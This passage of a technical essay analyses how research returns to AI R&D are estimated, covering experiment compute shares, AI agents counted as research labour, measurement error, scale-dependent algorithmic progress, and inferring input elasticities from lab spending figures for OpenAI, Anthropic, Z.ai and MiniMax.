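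The share of compute that goes to experiments matters for r only if it changes over time. An earlier study of the institute's models found that development took about half of the compute, compared with 82% for Olmo 3. At the same total compute, that increase means 64% more compute for experiments. Morrison and colleagues attribute it to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, the first and largest stage, and over 91% in every stage of post-training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. If the leading labs changed in the same way, their experiment compute grew faster than their total R&D compute.

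The share of compute that goes to R&D can also change. OpenAI's 2024 figures imply that about 74% of its compute spending went to R&D and the other $1.8 billion to serving customers. If that share fell to 50% while total spending tripled, R&D compute would only double. No lab has published figures over time that would show whether its share has fallen.

Dollars and chip-hours are also imperfect measures of how much computation a lab does. Denain and Wu point out that chips usually do less work per hour in experiments than in final runs, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. A lab that learned to keep its experimental chips busier would increase K without spending more.

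### Ideas from outside the lab

A lab's progress also depends on research that it didn't pay for. A lab that adopts Muon, for example, pays for some testing but not for the invention or the mathematicians' later improvement. Economists call such benefits spillovers. Denain and Wu also list rumors, training on text generated by a rival's model, studying how that model behaves, and learning that something is possible. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, for use in training.

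A lab's own inputs therefore understate the research behind its progress. Whether this biases r depends on how fast the outside research grows. Ho and Whitfill think researchers and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than in the labs. If so, total effort has grown more slowly than the labs' own effort, and dividing by the labs' growth rate makes r too low.

Their growth rates of 1.1 for A and about 1.15 for the labs' research effort give an r of 0.96. If half of the effort behind the labs' progress came from outside and that half grew at 0.4 a year, total effort grew at about 0.78 a year and r rises to 1.42. The bias would be smaller if academic ideas often fail at the scale of the largest models. It would reverse for a company that mostly copies rivals whose research is growing faster than its own.

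The higher r applies when everyone's effort doubles. If one lab doubled its effort while outside research stayed the same, it would at first get only half that return, or 0.71. The original 0.96 is therefore too low for the whole field but too high for a single lab. The difference matters for forecasts in which one company automates its research and keeps the results secret.

### AI agents as labour

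Headcount stopped measuring research labour once labs began to run AI agents. A simple way to add the agents to the human researchers, H, is:

L = H + A · K_inf / c

K_inf is the inference compute that runs research agents, and c is the compute needed to run the equivalent of one human researcher when A equals 1. As A rises, the same compute runs more agents.

A chip can then count as either input. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, and c is 500 chips. If A is 1 and the lab moves 1,000 chips from experiments to agents, it loses 1% of K and gains the equivalent of two researchers, or 0.2% of L. With an ε_K of 0.5, research effort falls by 0.4%. If A is 50, the same move adds the equivalent of 100 researchers, and effort rises by about 4%. If A triples every year, it grows from 1 to 50 in about three and a half years. Someone tracking only the lab's headcount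 and total research compute would see no change in either case.

Labs can move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on a model called Astra, and over the following week, compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), increased compute for experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

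The formula assumes that an AI agent can replace a human researcher at every task, and that c stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues instead treat AI labour as a separate input, K_inf · C^γ, where C is the capability of the model, so a better model adds labour even if the number of agents stays the same. Earlier work implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 on their scale for C. At those values, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, adds as much labour as running 16% to 35% more agents. They caution that this estimate of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

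AI labour has grown very quickly, but nobody has measured it in the same units as human labour. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports the hundredfold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding inference, but doesn't give the share itself. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been at most 1% six months earlier, and it may still have been small in July. Over the same period, OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), grew about 22-fold. OpenAI added that such figures don't measure research progress on their own.

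In September, OpenAI reported that until June, its research organization's agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing a median near zero in February and about $150 in June.

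If an agent's workday is worth q human workdays, total labour is 1 + 3.1q times human labour. Agents therefore add 31% to human labour if q is 0.1 and 310% if q is 1. If OpenAI's research staff grew 1.8-fold over the year, in line with the planned headcount, and agents contributed almost nothing at the start, total labour grew 2.4-fold with q at 0.1 and 7.4-fold with q at 1. The value of q is far more uncertain than the number of employees. A single value may not make sense, because agents still depend on people. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

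A lab's records of inference wouldn't settle the matter either, because much inference isn't labour. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, which the training program then scores. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues found that generating these answers took 87% of the energy used in its own part of post-training. The chips do the same kind of work when they run a coding agent, but this inference belongs under experiments or training. To classify inference correctly, the lab would have to record what each job was for.

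### The better-measured input gets the credit

Random counting errors bias a regression's estimates even if they average out to zero. When inputs rise together, the errors also change which input appears to matter.

Let compute and labour each have a true effect of 0.5 on progress, and let both vary equally in log terms. An analyst measures compute perfectly but makes random errors in counting labour, with a variance one tenth that of labour itself. Even with unlimited data, the regression gives the wrong effects:

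| Correlation between compute and labour | Estimated effect of compute | Estimated effect of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

When the correlation between compute and labour is 0.95, compute predicts about 90% of the variation in labour. Labour's separate effect has to be estimated from the other 10%, and the counting errors are about as large as that remainder, so they cut the estimate in half. The estimated effect of compute rises by nearly the same amount, because compute closely tracks the true amount of labour. The two estimates still add up to about 1, so their sum doesn't reveal the error. At a correlation of 0.99, which is ordinary for ten years of steady growth, labour appears to have almost no effect.

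If the analyst had miscounted compute instead, they would have attributed too much of the progress to labour. For the years before agents, it is hard to tell which way the estimate is biased, because the public data on experiment compute are at least as rough as those on staff. A second count of researchers could correct the bias from miscounting them if its errors were independent of those in the first. But newspapers and public datasets often rely on the same company statements and leaks, and so repeat the same mistakes.

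Since early 2026, labour has almost certainly been measured less accurately than compute at OpenAI, and the error is no longer random. Headcount leaves out AI agents, while total research compute includes the chips they run on. An analyst who used these two series would credit the agents' work to experiment compute, so the estimate of ε_K would be too high and compute would look like a tighter bottleneck than it is. The analyst would also understate the growth of research effort, which would raise the estimate of r.

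## When measured algorithmic progress itself depends on training compute

Miscounting researchers and chips distorts the denominator of r. The numerator, the growth of algorithmic efficiency A, is at least as prone to error because nobody observes A directly. Analysts observe each model's capability and roughly how much training compute it used. They estimate how much of the capability gain the extra compute would have produced by itself, and call the rest algorithmic progress.

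Cunningham and colleagues compare measuring algorithmic progress to the way economists calculate productivity, as the part of a country's growth that its capital and labor don't explain. The simplest version is C = A · T, where C is an index of capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, and T is training compute. If C rises 12-fold while T rises fourfold, A has tripled.

A leftover of this kind also includes whatever the analyst didn't count. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

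### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They collected data on hundreds of models and their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) gives the equation they fitted, here with different letters:

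loss = E + a/(q_N · N)^x + b/(q_D · D)^y

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. q_N and q_D describe how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its training text. Ho and colleagues assumed that both grow exponentially with the calendar date. Their fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year.

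That estimate covers only pretraining. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure that also reflects post-training, the "time horizon" tracked by METR, an organization that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time. Within two families of models, 1% more training compute raised the time horizon by about 0.45%. Dividing the growth of the time horizon by 0.45 gives the growth in compute that would have been needed without better algorithms, and subtracting the actual growth in compute leaves the growth of A. By this calculation, A grew 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

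Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress across all of training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Gains of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year correspond to natural logarithmic rates of about 1.1, 1.3 and 2.3.

Comparing individual models gives much more extreme estimates. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would grow 244-million-fold in a year. Estimates also depend on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months.

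### Labs that choose their scale

The equation that Ho and colleagues used gives every lab the same efficiency in the same year. Whitfill objects that some labs have better methods than others, and that they decide how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. Leaving out model size and the unavoidable loss, the equation becomes:

ln loss = constant − s · ln D − h · year − s · e

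Here s is the return to more text, h is the yearly improvement, and e is a lab's unobserved advantage over other labs that year. Efficiency grows at a yearly rate of h/s. Endogeneity also affects the measurement of A. If labs with better methods also train on more text, a regression without e overestimates s and underestimates progress. But a lab with better methods might need less text to beat its rivals, and then the regression underestimates s and overestimates progress.

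Whitfill simulated this using the original study's dates and dataset sizes and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated growth rate was 16.5% when the correlation between text and hidden advantage was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

The data hint that progress has been overestimated. In controlled experiments, where every model uses the same methods, s is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Dividing by a number nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two numbers could differ for many other reasons, and the original paper attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Taken literally, the correction would shrink progress over eleven years from 22,000-fold to about threefold, which is hard to believe because direct experiments have found more than threefold progress even in tiny models.

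### Testing old methods against new ones

Those experiments come from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training models with old and new methods. They began with a small model of 3.6 million parameters that used the Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind nearly all current language models. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

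Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula that transforms each unit's output) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding word positions improved it by 1.44. Using AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer gave a factor of 1.67, and moving the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range gave 1.87. Different schedules for the size of training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%.

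The gains from individual components also didn't multiply. Judging by the separate tests, going back to 2017-style versions of four components should have reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the actual reduction was only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one component at a time may therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

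They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the dominant type of language model before 2017. At about 10^15 FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations), the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Including other researchers' estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total gain to about 76-fold. That left a 290-fold gap.

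The gap shrank in experiments that varied the scale, using LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. The avoidable part of the loss fell as T^−0.067 for LSTMs and as T^−0.093 for modern Transformers. Because the Transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with compute, from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. At the training compute typical of 2017, the advantage is about 77 times on the fitted curves. A Transformer with 2017-style components had nearly the same slope as a modern one (0.089 versus 0.093), so later refinements mostly helped by a constant factor.

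Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on scale. In 2020, an influential paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" paper showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching from the older advice to the newer saves little compute at the scales Kaplan tested, but more at larger ones. They don't know how many developers followed the older advice.

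Extrapolated to the training compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else tested, plus mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOPs, all the progress might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring in ten years.

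### How solid is the result?

The total of 3,360 is fragile because the LSTM experiments stopped roughly five orders of magnitude short of 2023's training runs. Making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them at large sizes as they have on Transformers. The total is within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000, but this doesn't strongly confirm it, since Whitfill's criticism applies to the 22,000 figure.

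The share that depends on scale has changed less. MIT FutureTech, which produced the study, put it at 91% for 2025 compute levels in its summary of an earlier version.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also supports the claim about the Transformer. It compared published translation results and found that the original Transformer, using 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs, matched or beat its best English-to-French rival, which used 7.7 × 10^19. From this and a similar comparison with a larger Transformer, it estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency. The paper calls the Transformer a compute-dependent advance, meaning that most of its benefit appears at large scale, unlike compute-independent advances such as better position encoding.

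Sanderson and colleagues also tested compute-independent and compute-dependent advances on two sizes of nanoGPT. Together, the compute-independent advances gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline on the larger one. This fits the theory, but the models were too small to show whether the compute-dependent advances outperform the baseline at larger scales.

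Gundlach and colleagues may even have underestimated the role of scale. They treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOPs and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. The gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured how it changes with compute.

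Some gains shrink with scale, as Muon's did in the tests by Wen and colleagues, and gains from better data may shrink too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOPs per run. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

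The joint gain in their experiments was 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate of 3-fold. They give scale dependence, the choice of benchmarks and the omission of synthetic data as reasons. But the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The switch from LSTMs can't explain that fall, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and neither can the growth of training runs, because GPT-2's loss is a fixed target. Algorithms have therefore improved even without more training compute, and at this scale they have improved much faster than the short list of constant gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study would suggest.

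Larger datasets of past models haven't settled how much scale matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one index, but too few of its starting models differed enough in training compute to test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale.

### How much of measured progress comes from scale

Suppose measured efficiency is B · T^0.2, where T is training compute and B is the part that doesn't depend on it. If T grows 4.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate is 1.5, and T^0.2 grows at 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. If measured efficiency grows at 1.1, or threefold a year, about 0.3 of that comes from scale and the remaining 0.8, or 2.2-fold a year, comes from B.

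The labs got the 0.3 in that year by running methods they already had on more chips, so neither researchers nor experiments produced it. Researchers had to invent the Transformer first, but they did so in 2017, and its measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing afterwards.

The exponent of 0.2 is only an illustration. The true value depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with no new ideas. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.35. Compared with ordinary Transformers, their efficiency is always twice as high, so it doesn't grow. Readers therefore need to know the reference method to interpret a claim that efficiency triples every year.

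### Did scaling shape the search?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that C = A · T is wrong, and show how much this could matter with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

In this model, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then also rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. An analyst who calculated efficiency as C/T would see a tenfold increase and credit the researchers, although their algorithms hadn't changed. If a lab automated its research but bought no more chips, its capability would soon reach a limit of T².

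They also offer a different explanation, that labs may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up and wanted them. A lab that expected its compute to stay fixed would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to check that they worked. It might have looked instead for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs do to some extent today. Economists call this *directed technical change*. If this explanation is right, past progress is weak evidence of how fast a lab could progress with a fixed stock of chips, because no leading lab has seriously tried to do this.

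A little evidence suggests that such progress is possible. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. Forethought adds that each increase in scale may make new algorithms worth finding. Research at fixed compute might then go faster after a large build-up of compute than it would have before.

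### What this does to r and ε_K

Let κ be the exponent on T in measured efficiency, 0.2 in the example above. Under steady growth, the equation for measured progress gains a term:

measured g_A = r · [ε_K · g_K + (1 − ε_K) · g_L] + κ · g_T

Training and experiments use the same chips, so suppose T and K grow at the same rate. The effect of larger training runs then looks exactly like the effect of more experiments. The result depends on how the analyst gets ε_K. The table assumes a true r of 0.7, a true ε_K of 0.5 and a κ of 0.2. In the last column, labour also grows at the same rate as compute.

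| | True value | ε_K estimated from periods with different input growth | ε_K already known to be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ε_K | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Return to labour alone | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

An analyst who can separate compute from labour in the data will estimate the return to labour correctly but overstate the importance of experiments. An analyst who instead takes ε_K from another source, such as the lab's spending, will attribute to labour some of the progress that came from larger training runs. This second error makes self-sustaining acceleration look more likely than it is, because when the stock of chips is fixed, training compute T stops growing and the κ term disappears.

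Ho and Whitfill's growth rates gave an r of 0.96. Subtracting 0.3 for scale lowers it to 0.70. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold yearly progress would give an r of 2.0 before that subtraction. Uncertainty about A therefore affects r more than the choice of ε_K does.

Subtracting the whole 0.3 could also be a mistake. If labs deliberately looked for methods that suit large scale, the same researchers might have found other improvements instead with a fixed stock of chips, and 0.70 would be too low.

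## Inferring each input's weight from what labs spend

Since past growth rates can't determine ε_K, forecasters have mostly estimated it from how labs divide their budgets. If a lab buys its research effort as cheaply as possible, ε_K equals the share of its research spending that goes to experiment compute.

### Why the share equals the elasticity

Suppose a lab spends $60 million a year on experiment compute and $40 million on researchers, and ε_K is 0.5. If the lab moved $1 million from compute to researchers, it would lose 1.67% of its compute, which would lower effort by 0.83%. It would gain 2.5% more labour, which would raise effort by 1.25%. The lab would get about 0.4% more effort for the same money, so it can't have been minimizing its costs. Moving money in either direction gains nothing only if ε_K is 0.6, the same as compute's share of spending.

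To see this in general, let p_K be the price of a unit of compute and p_L the price of a unit of labour. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of effort:

(∂F/∂K) / p_K = (∂F/∂L) / p_L

The compute elasticity ε_K is (∂F/∂K) · K/F, and the labour elasticity is (∂F/∂L) · L/F. Substituting them into the equation gives

ε_K / (p_K · K) = (1 − ε_K) / (p_L · L)

The denominators are what the lab spends on compute and on labour. Solving for ε_K gives

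ε_K = p_K · K / (p_K · K + p_L · L)

which is compute's share of the total.

This derivation works for any σ. It assumes that the lab pays no more than necessary for its research effort, can buy as much of each input as it wants at a fixed price, and knows roughly what each input contributes. The lab doesn't have to be maximizing profit, so the derivation still holds if it is losing investors' money to win a race.

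### Ho and Whitfill's estimate

Ho and Whitfill combined this result with the growth rates given earlier (1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labour) to estimate r for frontier language models. The compute figure is the growth rate of OpenAI's yearly compute spending.

Their compute share came from OpenAI's 2024 budget. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 1/1.7, or 59%. Ho and Whitfill also tried a fuller version, which counted only research staff, added pay in equity and used a broader measure of research and development. That gave about 75%. They took the average, 67%, as their central value:

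r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The exact share hardly matters for r, which would be 0.99 with a share of 59% and 0.93 with 75%.

The share matters much more when compute is fixed. In the Cobb–Douglas case, it then cuts r by a factor of three, to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill applied the same cut to their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, where they had measured research effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates of r had been above 1 in all three fields, with wide uncertainty, and the cut brought them all below 1.

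One problem is that their growth rate for compute measures spending rather than quantity. If the price of computation was falling by about a quarter a year, or 0.3 in log terms, the quantity of compute grew at 1.6 and r drops to 0.81. Cunningham and colleagues show that one can also get the growth of effort by subtracting the average growth of input prices, weighted by spending shares, from the growth of total research spending. They add that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't.

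### What companies' accounts add

The $1 billion figure for research compute is too low because it leaves out most of OpenAI's experiments. Josh You's estimate for final runs implies that experiments accounted for about $4.5 billion of the company's $5 billion of R&D compute. Salaries were $700 million, so compute's share of the combined total would be 87%.

However, the salary figure is also too low. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which is based on the company's audited accounts, puts OpenAI's 2024 research and development expenses at $7.81 billion. If $5 billion of that was compute, the other $2.8 billion probably went in large part to research staff pay. Compute's share would then be 64%, close to the 59% that Ho and Whitfill started from, because the two corrections nearly cancel.

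The 2025 figures are less detailed. The Financial Times confirmed that OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* puts the part paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's main compute supplier, at $10.59 billion. If all of that paid for compute, compute's share of research and development spending was about 55%, but OpenAI may well have bought research compute from other companies too.

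Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax published more useful numbers in the prospectuses for their January 2026 listings. Epoch AI has extracted the amounts spent on research compute and staff, including stock-based pay. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the share of compute spending that Denain and Wu attributed to final training runs gives the spending on experiments, although their shares cover slightly different periods.

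The table collects these figures. The 2025 row for Anthropic uses projections that The Information reported that December. These projections don't separate staff costs from other expenses.

| Company and period | Compute | Labour, or the nearest available figure | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.5 billion (experiments) | $2.8 billion (R&D expenses other than compute) | 62% |
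| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion (R&D payments to Microsoft) | At least $8.4 billion (all other R&D expenses) | About 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (all R&D compute) | $2.9 billion (all expenses except compute) | 59% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $160 million (experiments) | $72 million (all staff) | 69% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $110 million (experiments) | $48 million (all staff) | 70% |

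Most of the labour figures are too high, because they include salespeople and administrators, or expenses other than pay. If only half the staff costs at the two Chinese companies went to researchers, their compute shares would be about 82%. But their staff costs may also leave out some research labour, since companies often hire contractors to label data. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay, which fits a compute share of two thirds.

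With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, raising compute's share from 55% to 82% lowers r from 1.00 to 0.90 and the return to labour alone from 0.45 to 0.16. In the Cobb–Douglas case, self-sustaining acceleration would require a return to labour of 1, so better accounting probably wouldn't change their conclusion by itself. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress could bring the return close to 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, a 55% compute share gives a return to labour of 0.94.

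### Anthropic's 2026 filing

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, but its prospectus does not provide a better share, because it combines compute and infrastructure expense for research and for serving customers in one figure. That figure was $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the total for the year through September at $18.8 billion.

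Anthropic's filing allows a rough lower bound on compute's share of research spending. The company had $33.2 billion of revenue in those nine months and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, so its operating expenses were about $34.5 billion. Subtracting compute and about $2 billion for matching charitable donations leaves $13.7 billion. If research used 60% of the compute, as the projections for 2025 imply, that compute cost $11.3 billion. Compute's share would then be 45% even if the whole $13.7 billion went to research labour, and 71% if a third of it did. The filing therefore doesn't narrow the range much.

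AI agents distort spending shares, just as they distort counts of researchers and chips. If a lab spends $67 million on research compute and $33 million on staff, compute's share is 67%. But if $15 million of that compute runs coding agents, the share spent on experiments is only 52%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend on inference for research. The missing data hardly matters for the 2024 numbers, but it could matter a lot for a share calculated from 2026 accounts.

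### When recorded prices are the wrong prices

The derivation uses what one more unit of each input costs the lab, while accounts show what the lab paid on average. The two can differ. For each input, divide the full cost of an extra unit, including whatever the lab gives up to get it, by the average price in the accounts. Let m be this ratio for compute divided by the same ratio for labour, and let s be compute's share of spending. Then

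ε_K = m · s / (m · s + 1 − s)

When m is 1, ε_K equals the share. With a share of 0.67, ε_K is 0.80 when m is 2 and 0.50 when m is 0.5.

A shortage of chips pushes m above 1. A lab that can't get as many chips as it wants at the going rate would gain more from another dollar of compute than from another dollar of salaries, so its spending share understates ε_K. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in 2026. Sacra reports that Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter mainly because it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. This purchase made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. If the next chip costs 50% more than the average one, and labour has no such gap, a share of 0.67 corresponds to an ε_K of 0.75.

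When customers are waiting, using a chip for research also costs a lab the revenue that chip could have earned by serving them. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times its total compute expense, including research. This doesn't mean that m was 2, because an extra chip may bring in less revenue than the average chip, and serving customers takes more than chips. But a lab in this situation would undervalue its research chips if it counted only what it pays to rent them.

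Buying ahead can instead make a lab's spending share overstate ε_K. According to Sacra, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments in November, about half of which falls due between 2031 and 2045. A lab that has ordered too many chips will keep using them for experiments long after the results stop being worth the original price, because leaving them idle saves little. Its spending share then reflects an old forecast. Some contracts are more flexible. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

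The derivation still works if NVIDIA charges every lab a monopoly price, because labs will cut back on chips until the last one is worth that price. It fails when the price per chip depends on how many a lab buys. For example, a bulk discount makes the next chip cheaper than the average, so m is below 1.

Labs' relationships with their suppliers make even the average price hard to interpret. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it, compete with it and buy its models. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of the company. Cape Fear Advisors also describe a credit facility that Amazon opens to Anthropic as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of compute. When the same company sells the chips, lends the money and owns part of the customer,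 a high price for one part of the deal may offset a low price for another.

The price of labour has a similar problem, because labs pay much of it in equity, and leaving equity out understates the cost. If OpenAI's researchers had received as much in equity as in salary in 2024, compute's share would have been 42% instead of 59%. But equity is hard to value. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so $100,000 of shares received at the start of that period might have been worth $1.6 million by the end, before allowing for dilution by new shares. The derivation should use the amount the company thought it was giving up when it made the offer, which may differ from an accountant's estimate.

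### A ninefold gap

A reader commenting on the online version of Whitfill and Wu's paper argued that the gap between elasticities and spending could be enormous. The reader guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from doubling its researchers, but 1.18 times from doubling its chips. Comparing the logarithms of these gains makes labour about 2.5 times as important as compute. The reader also estimated that Anthropic spends 0.28 times as much on researchers as on research compute. If research is Cobb–Douglas and the lab minimizes costs, these two ratios should be equal, but they differ by a factor of nine. The guessed gains imply an ε_K of 0.29, while the guessed budget implies 0.78.

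One author replied that the best available figures were OpenAI's $700 million and $1 billion, a ratio of 0.7. Using them reduces the gap to about 3.6, but replaces one company's spending with another's. The author otherwise accepted the main point. Hiring very quickly may cost more than the new salaries, bulk discounts may lower the price of extra compute, and both effects may have changed over time. The author suggested including the previous year's labour in the regression to account for some of this.

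For OpenAI's budget to be consistent with the reader's guess about marginal gains, these costs of fast growth would have to raise the total cost of an extra researcher to about 3.6 times their recorded pay, if compute was correctly priced. Some of that increase is believable, because new people take time from experienced ones, and a lab that outbids its rivals for one researcher may have to raise the pay of the others. But the guess could also be wrong, since it was one person's opinion about a lab's internal returns, offered with question marks.

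If the reader was right and ε_K is 0.29, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates give an r of 1.12 and a return to labour of 0.80, which is about two and a half times their figure but still below 1. Starting from their 67% share, the return to labour reaches 1 only if extra researchers are worth more than ten times as much as extra chips, relative to their recorded costs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, a factor of 1.8 is enough. In that case, moderate errors in the prices could determine whether the return to labour reaches 1, and nobody can rule out errors of that size.

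### Shares as evidence of what labs believe

Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if a lab doesn't minimize its costs perfectly, its spending shares reflect its beliefs about what more of each input would contribute, and so are still some evidence about the elasticities. This is reasonable, since the people who set a lab's budget see the results of its experiments and outsiders mostly don't.

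If a lab's managers overestimate the value of experiments, its budget still shows what they believe, and one can ask how likely they are to be wrong. But if they want twice as many chips and can't get them, the budget doesn't show what they believe. The beliefs of different labs also aren't independent evidence. OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax may all spend roughly two thirds of their research money on compute because each has found that this works, or because the other two saw OpenAI succeed that way.

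Even a perfectly measured compute share of spending, from a lab with no constraints, would give ε_K only for that year's mix of compute and labour, and would provide no evidence about σ. If ε_K is 0.67 today, ten times the labour with the same compute would multiply research effort by 1.4 if σ is 0.5, by 2.1 if σ is 1, and by 2.9 if σ is 2. Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut applies to the case where σ is 1, in which the compute share stays at two thirds however much labour a lab adds. Testing whether the share stays constant requires observing what labs choose at different prices.

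## Inferring substitution from wages and chip prices

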